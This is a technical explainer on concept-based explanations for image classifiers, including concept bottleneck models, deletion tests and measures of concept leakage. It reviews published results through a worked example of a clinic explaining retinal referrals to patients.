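In the FACE team's own experiment on everyday photographs, the deletion scores were 0.48 for ICE, 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.89 for FACE. The difference was smaller on celebrity portraits, with 0.60 for CRAFT and 0.64 for FACE. For one portrait class, "gray hair", FACE highlighted facial features and CRAFT highlighted the hair. The team concludes from this that the network relies on facial features, but the small difference in portrait scores, averaged over four classes, is weak support for that claim.

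Akash and colleagues later compared all four methods on 500 classes of everyday photographs, 364 kinds of scene, and two sets of medical images. Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

| Method | Everyday photographs | Scenes | Retinas | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 / 0.902 | 0.972 / 0.880 | 0.980 / 0.954 | 0.980 / 0.418 |
| FACE | 0.952 / 0.939 | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.980 / 0.863 | 0.790 / 0.254 |
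| CRAFT | 0.918 / 0.808 | 0.868 / 0.828 | 0.980 / 0.850 | 0.940 / 0.366 |
| ICE | 0.907 / 0.545 | 0.887 / 0.631 | 0.980 / 0.455 | not reported |

LAD did well on retinas but had a low deletion score on skin lesions. Its concepts there mostly marked the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, so deleting them left much of the evidence from the interior untouched. The names still sounded medical, such as "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" for melanoma.

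To test whether the phrases matter, Akash and colleagues let the method learn the amounts freely instead of taking them from CLIP. On everyday photographs, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards patterns the classifier uses. That may be true within LAD, but CRAFT and FACE reached 0.808 and 0.939 without any language. The experiment also compares names with no names, so it doesn't test whether the names are right. The scores in the table don't test this either, because they would stay the same if someone swapped "haemorrhage" and "exudate" after the fitting. Repeating the experiment with phrases from an unrelated class would be more informative.

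### Activations that no photograph produces

Deletion can also mislead about the patterns themselves, because the edited activation may be unlike any the network computes from a real image. Suppose a pattern for the orange background of the retina is equally strong in every photograph and always adds 3 to the logit for "refer". A haemorrhage adds 1, and a constant subtracts 3.5. Eyes with a haemorrhage have a logit of 0.5, so the classifier refers them, while the others have −0.5. Deleting the background lowers these values to −2.5 and −3.5, so the classifier refers nobody. The deletion test would rank the background above haemorrhages, although the background cannot explain why one patient was referred and another was not.

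Something similar happened in FaCT, where deleting only a few concepts in an early layer cut accuracy sharply. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced the fall to a small set of concepts that were active in every image and probably represented the average activation. When they exempted these concepts from deletion, the sharp fall disappeared, though FaCT's ranking still did better than the alternatives. They take the original fall as a sign that FaCT's concept contributions are faithful. The network clearly needed those concepts, but a fall that occurs for every image does little to explain any one prediction.

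In the example, the rest of the network only adds numbers, so its output for an impossible activation is predictable. When several nonlinear layers follow, the output may depend on calculations that training never tested. A blank activation, the starting point for insertion, has the same problem. The clinic can reduce this problem by setting a concept's amount to a value from similar photographs instead of zero. The background would then stay as it is, while the haemorrhage could drop to the level of a healthy eye.

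Some networks can also bypass the edited concepts. On a vision transformer, LAD scored 0.98 for insertion and 0.02 for deletion, but neither score was a fair test because the classifier's final step used a separate part of the activation that the edits left intact. The concept maps were also poor. For example, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head.

### Patterns without a good name

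A method that picks the closest phrase always returns one, even if none fits. Yamauchi and colleagues treat uniformly low similarities, or a ranking that keeps changing, as signs that the set of phrases is too small. The clinic could also add phrases that are certainly wrong, such as "guitar strings", and reject any name whose similarity isn't clearly higher than theirs.

A name that passes still needs testing on new photographs. If the proposed name for pattern 17 is "haze", graders who don't know the pattern's values could look for haze in 100 photographs where the pattern is strong and 100 where it is weak. If they find haze in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, the name fits well. If they find it in 90 of the first and 70 of the second, the pattern represents something narrower, or something else that often accompanies haze.

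If some patches show blood and others show bends in a vessel, a further factorisation may separate the two. If they all show the same thing but no single word fits, a longer description such as "a pale veil over the lower half of the image" helps the patient more than the closest single word.

If nobody can name the pattern, the clinic should still include it in the explanation of the prediction. Suppose haemorrhages contribute 1.2 to one patient's logit, pattern 17 contributes 1.8, and everything else 0.5. The clinic could write in its letter that haemorrhages accounted for about a third of the score and an unidentified pattern for about half. Giving only haemorrhages as the reason would leave out about two thirds of the score. With so much unidentified, someone who is allowed to see the photograph should look at it before the letter goes out.

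## Building a classifier that predicts from named concepts

The clinic would have no unidentified patterns to report if its classifier could use only named concepts. In such a classifier, called a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the first part scores each concept in the image, and the second part predicts the class from those scores alone. Researchers had tried the idea on faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it with a simple method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one number per concept, then train those numbers to match concept labels.

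Suppose the clinic builds a CBM with three concepts. It first relabels its blurred photographs according to what a sharp repeat photograph showed, so that the staff's habit of marking them "refer" no longer affects training. The second part of the model multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. One patient's photograph gives these values:

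| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Microaneurysms | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Blurred image | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

With a bias of −1.5, the logit is 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.0, and the probability of "refer" is 0.73. The last column is the explanation, and the clinic can check it by setting the haemorrhage score to 0, which lowers the logit to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31. The model would then not refer the patient, so "refer, because of haemorrhages" correctly describes the calculation.

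This test changes only the score. Removing the blood from the photograph itself might also lower the microaneurysm score. The list also doesn't explain how the network computed 0.9 from the pixels, and that network is as hard to inspect as any other.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires images labeled for the class and every concept. Let g be the part that turns an image x into concept scores g(x), and h the part that turns those scores into a logit. The usual loss for a yes-or-no label is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Suppose the patient has both findings, the photograph is sharp, and "refer" is correct. The class loss is then −ln 0.73 = 0.31. The concept losses are −ln 0.9, −ln 0.6 and −ln 0.8, which total 0.84.

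Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits h to the class labels, with the true concept labels as h's input.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits h to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the class loss plus λ times the concept losses, summed over all images.

The number λ sets how much the concept losses count. For this patient, the joint loss is 1.15 if λ is 1, but 0.32 if λ is 0.01. In the second case, the concept losses add less than 0.01 to the total, so training may make a score match its concept less closely if that improves the class prediction.

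The training procedure also affects h's weights. If g tends to score haemorrhage too high in blurred photographs, sequential training can compensate with a negative weight for blur, as in the example. Independent training can't make this correction, because h learns from concept labels that don't contain g's mistakes.

The team tested the procedures on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee models predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

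| Training | Knees: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its last figure comes from linear probes on its activations. The bottleneck did not lower accuracy on the knee task, probably because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

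The low concept error for birds doesn't show that the model detected each feature in the photograph. The team gave all birds of a species the same labels by majority vote, so a crow was labelled as having black wings even if its wings were out of view. A model could get such labels right by recognising the species. This may be why the bottleneck models described earlier "correctly" marked features that were not visible in a sparrow's photograph.

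Joint training usually gives more accurate class predictions, while sequential training learns more robust concepts, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022). Koh and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they replaced predicted knee scores with the radiologists' labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, and independent training gave the best results once all ten were correct. But in a joint model with λ at 0.01, the corrections slightly increased the error. Its concept scores evidently no longer had the same meaning as the labels, so they are a poor explanation of the model's predictions, even when those predictions are accurate.

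Explaining a prediction as a list of weights times scores requires h to be a linear layer. But the knee models used a small nonlinear network for h, and corrections helped less when the team replaced it with a linear layer. The team could not explain why.

### Bottlenecks that need fewer labels

Koh and colleagues' method requires a label for every concept in every training image. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid this by keeping the early layers of a trained network and fitting a CAV for each concept. They need only 50 pairs of images per concept, which can come from a different dataset. An image's concept score is v · a divided by the squared length of v, where a is the activation and v the CAV. They then train a new linear layer on these scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. If a haemorrhage CAV also responds to microaneurysms,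 the haemorrhage score will too.

The loss in accuracy varied widely. On one set of skin photographs, with eight concepts, the chance that a malignant lesion scored above a benign one fell only from 96.3% to 94.7%. On a second set, it fell from 82.1% to 73.6%, although the paper describes the post-hoc CBM as matching the original model there too. On everyday pictures in 100 classes, accuracy dropped from 70% to 52%.

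If there are no concept images, the text half of CLIP can turn a phrase such as "stripes" into a vector that replaces the CAV. Using these vectors raised accuracy on the 100 classes to 60%, but the method only works when the classifier is built on CLIP's image network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of a melanoma.

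*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that works with any trained network, not only CLIP's. GPT-3 writes a list of concept phrases, and CLIP scores each phrase against each training image. The method then fits a linear layer on top of the network, so that each of the layer's outputs rises and falls with CLIP's scores for one phrase. It drops phrases whose outputs match CLIP's scores poorly on new images. The bottleneck reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 72.0% on everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and from 76.7% to 74.3% on birds.

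Class accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of CLIP's concept labels. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports a bird classifier that used CLIP's scores directly and got 76% of the species right but only 24% of the concepts. For medical images, Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend using expert labels where these exist.

Their explanations measure each score from its average over the training images. If the haemorrhage score averages 0.2 in the clinic's photographs, the patient's score of 0.9 contributes 2.0 × 0.7 = 1.4 instead of 1.8. A healthy eye with a score of 0 contributes −0.4, which the list would show as "NOT haemorrhages". The absence of a concept can therefore appear as a reason, as in one of the team's examples, where the lack of a rosy breast counted in favour of "red-headed woodpecker". Measuring from the average doesn't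 change the logit, but the letter should then describe how the photograph differs from an average one.

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) extend the label-free method by having CLIP score the phrases at many points of each image. Every concept then has a map as well as a score, and the clinic could use the map to write "above the centre of the retina" in a letter. They report higher accuracy than earlier CBMs and, on some datasets, than the original network.

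### Labels from an object detector

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's scores with labels from an object detector, a model that draws a box around anything in an image that matches a phrase. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence. The method drops phrases that never get a box, such as "loud music". It also trains the classifier on crops of the boxes, so that the classifier learns each concept with less of its surroundings.

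The detector searches each image only for concepts listed for that image's own class. If "haemorrhage" is listed only under "refer", the detector will never label a small haemorrhage in a photograph marked "do not refer". The concept labels then carry information about the class, which can cause leakage.

VLG-CBM also gives short explanations. Some earlier bottlenecks used as many as 10,000 concepts, which makes their decisions hard to explain, as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out. Oikarinen and colleagues limited the last layer to 25 to 35 concepts per class, and Srivastava and colleagues limited it to an average of five. With an average of five, VLG-CBM correctly classified 75.8% of the birds and 73.2% of the everyday photographs, within three percentage points of the original networks' accuracy.

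The shorter list matters because a letter has room for only a few reasons. Srivastava and colleagues took several trained bird models and deleted all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed the label-free model's predictions for 49% of the images, those of LaBo, another model that uses CLIP's scores, for 81%, and VLG-CBM's for 0.12%. Printing the top five reasons from a model that uses thirty can therefore omit reasons that decided the prediction.

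### The accuracy cost in 2026

Gong and colleagues' method, PCBM-ReD, draws its concepts from the network instead of a list written in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in CLIP's activations. A model that handles both images and text describes the images in which each pattern is strongest, and a language model condenses the descriptions into phrases. The method then selects phrases one at a time, each time adding the one whose text vector most improves a reconstruction of the activations from the selected phrases' vectors. For a new image, it approximates the activation as a weighted sum of a few of these vectors and predicts the class from that sum alone. The weights serve as concept scores.

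Gong and colleagues compare several versions built on the same CLIP network. The figures are averages over two sets of small everyday pictures and one set of bird pictures.

| Model | Source of concept labels or scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier without concepts | none | 77.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | labelled images or CLIP's text vectors | 68.0% |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP's scores for each phrase | 71.3% |
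| VLG-CBM | object detector | 73.7% |
| PCBM-ReD | reconstruction of CLIP's activations | 76.9% |

The comparison puts VLG-CBM at a disadvantage. Its figure matches an average that Srivastava and colleagues calculated over models with 5 to 30 concepts per class, and most of those models had a tighter limit than the label-free model.

With a larger CLIP network, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 tasks, compared with 87.4% without concepts. The loss was greater on skin tumours, where accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.4%. Gong and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models lack the terminology to describe such images precisely. In their examples, "mix of brown, black, gray colors" is the first reason given for both basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and a common mole, so a patient without the photograph would learn very little from it.

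By 2026, a bottleneck did not have to reduce accuracy much on everyday images. But PCBM-ReD's accuracy comes partly from how closely the phrases can reconstruct the original activation. The better the reconstruction, the less the bottleneck restricts the information the classifier can use, regardless of what the phrases mean.

### Passing on more than the named scores

Another way to recover accuracy is to give the last layer information besides the scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do this in PCBM-h. After training the bottleneck, they add a side channel, a second linear layer that runs directly from the activation to the class. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes this layer as learning to predict the difference between the bottleneck's prediction and the correct one. On the 100 classes of everyday pictures, the side channel raised accuracy from 52% to 68%,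 close to the original 70%.

Suppose a side channel adds 1.5 to the patient's logit, raising it to 2.5 and the probability of "refer" to 0.92. Setting the haemorrhage score to 0 now lowers the logit only to 0.7, which still gives a probability of 0.67. Haemorrhages still contribute 1.8 and remain at the top of the list, but the model would refer the patient without them.

Even this test may be misleading because, as Koh and colleagues warn, a side channel can carry its own information about a listed concept. Part of the 1.5 might come from haemorrhages, and setting the haemorrhage score to 0 would not remove that part. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) accordingly says that the gain in accuracy comes with a loss of faithfulness to the bottleneck.

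Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their side channel changed the bottleneck's prediction only when it was wrong, though they accept that the side channel may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Their accuracy figures suggest that this happens often. For at least 16 of every 100 everyday pictures, the named concepts led to the wrong class and the side channel corrected it. An explanation of those predictions that listed only the concepts would be false. The clinic would have to add a line for the side channel, such as "unnamed features: 1.5".

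The incremental method is meant to replace the side channel with more named concepts. In Gong and colleagues' comparison across the 11 tasks, it reached 83.4%, four points below the classifier without concepts.

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, pass on extra information less visibly. They represent each concept by a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score. For each image, the network computes one embedding for the concept being present and another for its being absent, then mixes them according to the concept's probability. Two photographs with a haemorrhage probability of 0.9 can therefore have different embeddings, say (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the last layer's weights are 2 and 1, "haemorrhages" adds 2 to the first photograph's logit and 3 to the second's, although the list shows the same word and probability for both. The embedding's second number might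 represent the size of the haemorrhage, which would be a fair part of the reason, or it might represent blur.

### Rebuilding the classifier or explaining the old one

A CBM's list of concepts explains the CBM's own predictions. A post-hoc CBM keeps most of the old network, but its last layer is new and is trained on the correct labels, not on the old classifier's predictions. The reasons for its predictions can therefore differ from the reasons for the old classifier's.

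Suppose a blurred photograph has scores of 1.0 for haemorrhages, 0.9 for microaneurysms and 0.8 for blur. The clinic's new model gives it a logit of 2.0 + 1.35 − 0.8 − 1.5 = 1.05 and refers the patient, mainly because of haemorrhages. The old classifier also referred this patient, but because of blur, which counts against referral in the new model. Comparing the two predictions would not reveal that the reasons differ.

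Training the new model to imitate the old one helps only partly. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues trained a bottleneck to reproduce CLIP's class probabilities. On images from 100 everyday classes, its top prediction matched CLIP's 92.9% of the time with all 4,751 concepts and 69% of the time with 250. The team calls the explanations faithful by construction, which is true for the bottleneck's own predictions. But even with all the concepts, the bottleneck explains a prediction CLIP didn't make for about 7% of the images, and where the two agree, CLIP may have used different concepts.

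Rebuilding makes most sense before a classifier is in use, especially if experts already define the classes by concepts they can label, as with the knee grades. It may also reduce the training data needed and make the classifier less dependent on backgrounds. On knees, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the images did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. When Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched their species, joint CBMs misclassified 48% of the images and ordinary networks 63%. The researchers caution that this advantage depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes in the images.

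To explain decisions the old classifier has already made, the clinic has to examine that classifier, using CAVs or discovered patterns, even though the concept scores will probably be less accurate. If the clinic later switches to a CBM, it should record which model made each referral and keep a working copy of the old one. Otherwise, a patient who asks about last year's letter could receive reasons from a model that had no part in the decision.

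## Testing whether a bottleneck's concepts mean what their names say

Inspecting how a concept bottleneck model gets from its concept scores to a class doesn't show what those scores mean. A score named "haemorrhages" may fail to track haemorrhages, or it may track them well but also carry extra information about the class, a fault called leakage. Either fault can make the patient's letter wrong while the model's accuracy stays high.

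### How 0.9 can mean something different from 0.8

Suppose 200 of the clinic's 1,000 photographs show haemorrhages. The eye doctors refer only 100 patients, all of them from these 200 and all because of exudates. The clinic builds a CBM whose only concept is haemorrhages. If the concept's score were exactly 1 for photographs with haemorrhages and 0 for the rest, the model could not separate the 100 patients who need referral from the other 100 with haemorrhages.

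But training also penalises wrong classes, so the network may learn to score haemorrhages at 0.9 when exudates are present and at 0.8 when exudates are absent. Both scores are above 0.5, so a test of concept accuracy counts both as correct. With a weight of 40 and a bias of −34, the last layer turns 0.9 into a logit of 2 and 0.8 into a logit of −2, or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If photographs without haemorrhages score 0.1, the model classifies all 1,000 correctly but produces 100 letters that say "because of haemorrhages" when the reason was exudates.

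Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the class, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted scores. H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the class, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. In the example, someone who knows the true concept is uncertain only about the 200 photographs with haemorrhages, where the odds are even, so H(y | c) is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits. The score removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.2 bits.

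Both entropies have to be estimated. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the class from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. They estimate the leakage as the difference between the two classifiers' average losses on new images. When they tested this on artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with that amount. But the estimates also depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which true leakage cannot be. A small positive estimate from a few hundred photographs may therefore be noise.

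### From the first warnings to several measures

The first evidence of leakage came in 2021. One team produced the heatmaps that lay outside the relevant part of the bird. Another, Mahinpei and colleagues, showed that the last layer can use information about the class or other concepts when the scores are continuous. Makonnen and colleagues add that, in the same experiments, scores restricted to 0 and 1 leaked too, though less. A yes-or-no score can leak through its mistakes. If the clinic's model answered "no haemorrhage" for the 100 patients with haemorrhages but no exudates, it would sort all the patients correctly but get the haemorrhage concept wrong for those 100.

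Later measures look at one concept at a time. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses concept-task leakage, which is [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)]/H(y), or zero if that is negative. I(ĉ; y) is the information the concept's score carries about the class, and I(c; y) is the information the true concept carries about it. In the example, these are 0.47 and 0.27 bits, and H(y) is 0.47 bits, which gives a leakage of about 0.43. The companion measure, inter-concept leakage, compares the information two scores share with the information the two true concepts share.

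The concept-task leakage measure can miss real leakage because it compares only amounts of information. If a concept score tracks haemorrhages poorly, it loses some information about the class, and that loss can offset the information that leaks in from exudates.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. In the example, the best possible accuracy is 90% and the model reaches 100%, so the surplus is ten points. A surplus proves leakage, but a model that leaks may show no surplus if it also makes other mistakes. The measure does not suit models with a side channel, because they are designed to exceed that best accuracy.

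### Random concepts with good accuracy

A bottleneck can classify accurately with random numbers in place of concept scores, just as it can with random strings as concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the layer that computes concept scores with random weights and trained only the last layer. On pictures from 100 everyday classes, accuracy rose with the number of random scores and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks of the same size with real concepts, taken from the Broden dataset, from a database of common knowledge or from a language model, did only slightly better. They found the same pattern on pictures of birds, ten everyday classes and computer-drawn shapes.

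This is because the last layer can undo the random mixing. Take the earlier two-number layer with the logit 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂, and suppose the random weights give a "haemorrhage" score of a₁ + a₂ and a "microaneurysm" score of a₁ − a₂. A last layer that weights these scores by 0.1 and 0.7 gives exactly the original logit. For the activation (4, 2), the scores are 6 and 2, and the logit is 0.6 + 1.4 = 2, as before. A letter based on this model would name two medical findings, but the names would have no connection to what the model computed.

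Real layers have far more numbers, but their activations usually vary in far fewer independent directions than the layer has numbers. If the activations of a 2,000-number layer varied in only 50 directions, 50 random scores would be enough to recover every activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove this for activations that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Earlier mathematics gives a similar result for curved sets of activations. The number of scores needed grows in proportion to the number of directions, but only slowly with layer size. Real activations meet these conditions only roughly, which fits the gradual rise in the experiments.

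### Why the scores miss their concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the images it has to classify. A bottleneck that is faithful in this sense can still give an unfaithful explanation, because a score can match its concept and have no effect on the prediction. The team identifies two causes of mismatched scores.

One problem is that the probe images may differ from the images to be classified. For example, the clinic might fit its haemorrhage score on textbook photographs from another camera, with a lighter background. Schmalwasser and colleagues test for this by training a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets using their activations. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the difference between the sets as 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. Under certain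 assumptions, the concept error on the new images exceeds the error on the probe images by at most half this value, plus an allowance for sample size.

This is a weak guarantee, because with ε at 0.1 the difference is 1.6, and the concept error could be as much as 80 percentage points higher. The estimated difference still worked well as a warning. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 across pairs of image sets with computer-drawn shapes and above 0.85 for birds, although the bird test involved only two datasets. The check saves labelling work because it needs no concept labels for the clinic's own photographs.

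The other cause is systematic error in automatic labels. Suppose a labelling model makes random mistakes on 25% of the photographs. Then 75% of the photographs with haemorrhages are labelled "present", and so are 25% of those without. The scores that best fit these labels are 0.75 and 0.25, less confident than they should be but still on the correct side of 0.5. If the labelling model instead labels every eye with microaneurysms as having haemorrhages, the best-fitting score will also be high for eyes that have only microaneurysms, and adding more photographs labelled this way will not correct it.

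### Perfect classes from wrong concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both causes on Elements, the dataset of computer-drawn shapes. They took a network trained on pictures with several objects, kept it fixed, and built bottlenecks that sorted pictures of one object into 36 classes. The true concepts determine the class, so the team knew the correct rule from concepts to classes. They compared that rule with a last layer trained on each bottleneck's own scores.

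| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct on task images | Class accuracy, trained last layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True labels, several objects of which at least one has the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True labels, visually very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
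| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3, used in the same way as CLIP | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

All eight bottlenecks did extremely well on the usual measure (third column), but their results differed under the correct rule. With probe images that looked very different, the rule got only 21% of the classes right, so the trained last layer was not using the scores as their names suggest. With Grounding DINO's labels, the rule was right 4% of the time, barely better than guessing (1/36, or about 3%). Random label errors did little harm.

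The second column can also mislead. Grounding DINO's bottleneck had 85% of its concepts right and still failed almost completely. Each picture shows only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent, and a model that rarely marks a concept as present will be right most of the time. According to the team, the detector had trouble finding most of these concepts, though it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. In the second row, only 70% of the concepts were right, but the rule worked almost perfectly. The scores probably ranked the concepts correctly but fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

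The result for Grounding DINO is close to a worst case, because the detector learned from natural photographs and the test pictures show plain shapes on a white background. It should do better on birds, but the team doesn't report the correct-rule test for them. The team did find that the errors all three labelling models made on birds were systematic.

The paper also proposes choosing the labelling model whose errors correlate least with the network's activations. Grounding DINO is the best of the three by this criterion, with an average of 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but its bottleneck did worst under the correct rule. The criterion also requires true labels, and a clinic that has them can count each model's errors directly.

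### When low leakage means little

A leakage score cannot replace the comparison with true concepts. Makonnen and colleagues' measure was between 0.0040 and 0.0048 for the four bottlenecks with true labels, almost the same for the correct concepts as for the worst ones. This is because the true concepts determine the class on these shapes, so H(y | c) is zero and the scores cannot add information about the class, however wrong they are. A second published leakage measure was highest (0.56) for the bottleneck with correct concepts and lowest (0.41) for the one with the very different probe images.

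Low leakage can also mean that the model ignores its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured concept-task leakage in four kinds of bottleneck trained on their robot pictures. It was 0.052 for a standard CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a model that represents concepts as probability distributions. For an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and classes fit together, it was only 0.002, and inter-concept leakage was zero. These figures come from a single training run. The energy-based model's leakage is low because the model predicts the class directly from the image unless someone corrects a concept. Its concept scores contain almost no extra information, but they also play no part in the prediction, so a letter based on them would be false.

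In a more revealing test from the same benchmark, the researchers round a model's own concept answers to yes or no and give them back to it. Rounding changes no answer, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on the exact values. When CLIP labelled the concepts, the label-free CBM's accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points on the robots they tested this way. It fell by 5 to 15 points when they gave the model the correct answers instead.

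Both halves of the test are necessary because rounding also discards the model's uncertainty. If a model scores haemorrhages at 0.55, rounding up to 1 overstates the evidence. Concept embedding models trained on the correct list lost 16 points when given their own rounded answers but gained 18 when given the true ones, so they evidently used the concepts.

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the correction test on real photographs. On skin lesions, correcting all seven concepts raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free CBM started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and ended at 68.8%. On 25 bird species, the label-free CBM started at 84.8% and the one trained on labels at 39.6%. Correcting every concept lowered the label-free model's accuracy to 44.5% and raised the other's to 70.6%. Anyone choosing by class accuracy before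 the corrections would have picked the model whose concepts were less trustworthy. The bird figures come from one training run, but the gap is very large.

### Is leakage always harmful?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from how these models are trained. Training requires each score to predict its concept, but doesn't require it to contain only information about that concept. A score could in principle encode the whole image and still predict its concept.

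Their clearest evidence comes from pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. A CBM predicted the shape with 100% accuracy, even though its concepts reveal little about it. Two designs that restrict what reaches the last layer got 29.7%, so roughly 70 points of the CBM's accuracy came from something other than the named concepts. The CBM's scores also held information the task didn't need. They removed 21% of the uncertainty about the shape's orientation, compared with 43% for an ordinary network's activations.

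Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a third term to the loss as a remedy. It pulls the scores of all images with the concept towards one fixed value and the scores of all images without it towards another. In the clinic's example, this would push the 0.9 and the 0.8 together and erase the information about exudates. In the strictest setting, accuracy on the three-dimensional shapes fell to 30.1%. The team does not consider this drop a drawback, because the earlier accuracy had depended on information that was missing from every explanation.

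The remedy was much less effective on photographs. On ten everyday classes, the scores of a standard CBM removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about properties missing from the concept list. The strictest setting lowered this only to 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. On birds, it lowered the figure from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. The team acknowledges that removing this extra information completely remains difficult when images vary widely.

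The opposing argument starts from the fact that concept lists are almost never complete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that if the class depends on something missing from the list, a model without leakage cannot be accurate. In the clinic's example, with haemorrhages as the only concept, a leak-free model must either miss 100 patients who need a specialist or refer 100 who don't, and few clinics would accept that in return for a tidier explanation.

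Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The model must keep class information missing from the listed concepts, and it must keep that information separate from the concepts, so that correcting "haemorrhages" changes only the model's information about haemorrhages. To encourage this, he adds a loss term that penalises wrong class predictions when all the listed concepts have their true values.

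He tested the idea on birds with a list of 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers classified 73.3% of the images correctly, compared with 47.6% for a leak-free CBM. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two training runs of the leak-free model (4.5). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.0. The leaky model seems to have used the named concepts in much the same way as the leak-free one.

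Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can do harm. Some leaky models hardly responded to corrections until he added the loss term, and he accepts that leaked information may include shortcuts that fail on new kinds of images. The robot benchmark contains an example. Concept embedding models stored foot shapes that were absent from the training pictures, and a probe fitted to robots with these new feet identified the shape 99% of the time. But a probe fitted to the training robots was right only 30–90% of the time on the new feet, and the models made little use of the information.

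One of his arguments is weak for a reader without the image. He holds that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. An incomplete list cannot explain why the doctors referred a patient, but it can explain how the model got from scores to class, because the model uses only the scores in that step. The comparison of weights is also weak, because five hundred small contributions can outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point difference in accuracy must come mostly from the unnamed numbers.

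The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, a separate variable for useful information that the concept list lacks, so that each named score would contain only what its name describes. This is close to what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. An eye doctor who sees the photograph and can correct the concepts may reasonably prefer the more accurate model. The patient with the letter can accept unnamed information if it has its own line, but cannot tell when exudates have been counted as "haemorrhages".

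### Checks before the clinic trusts the names

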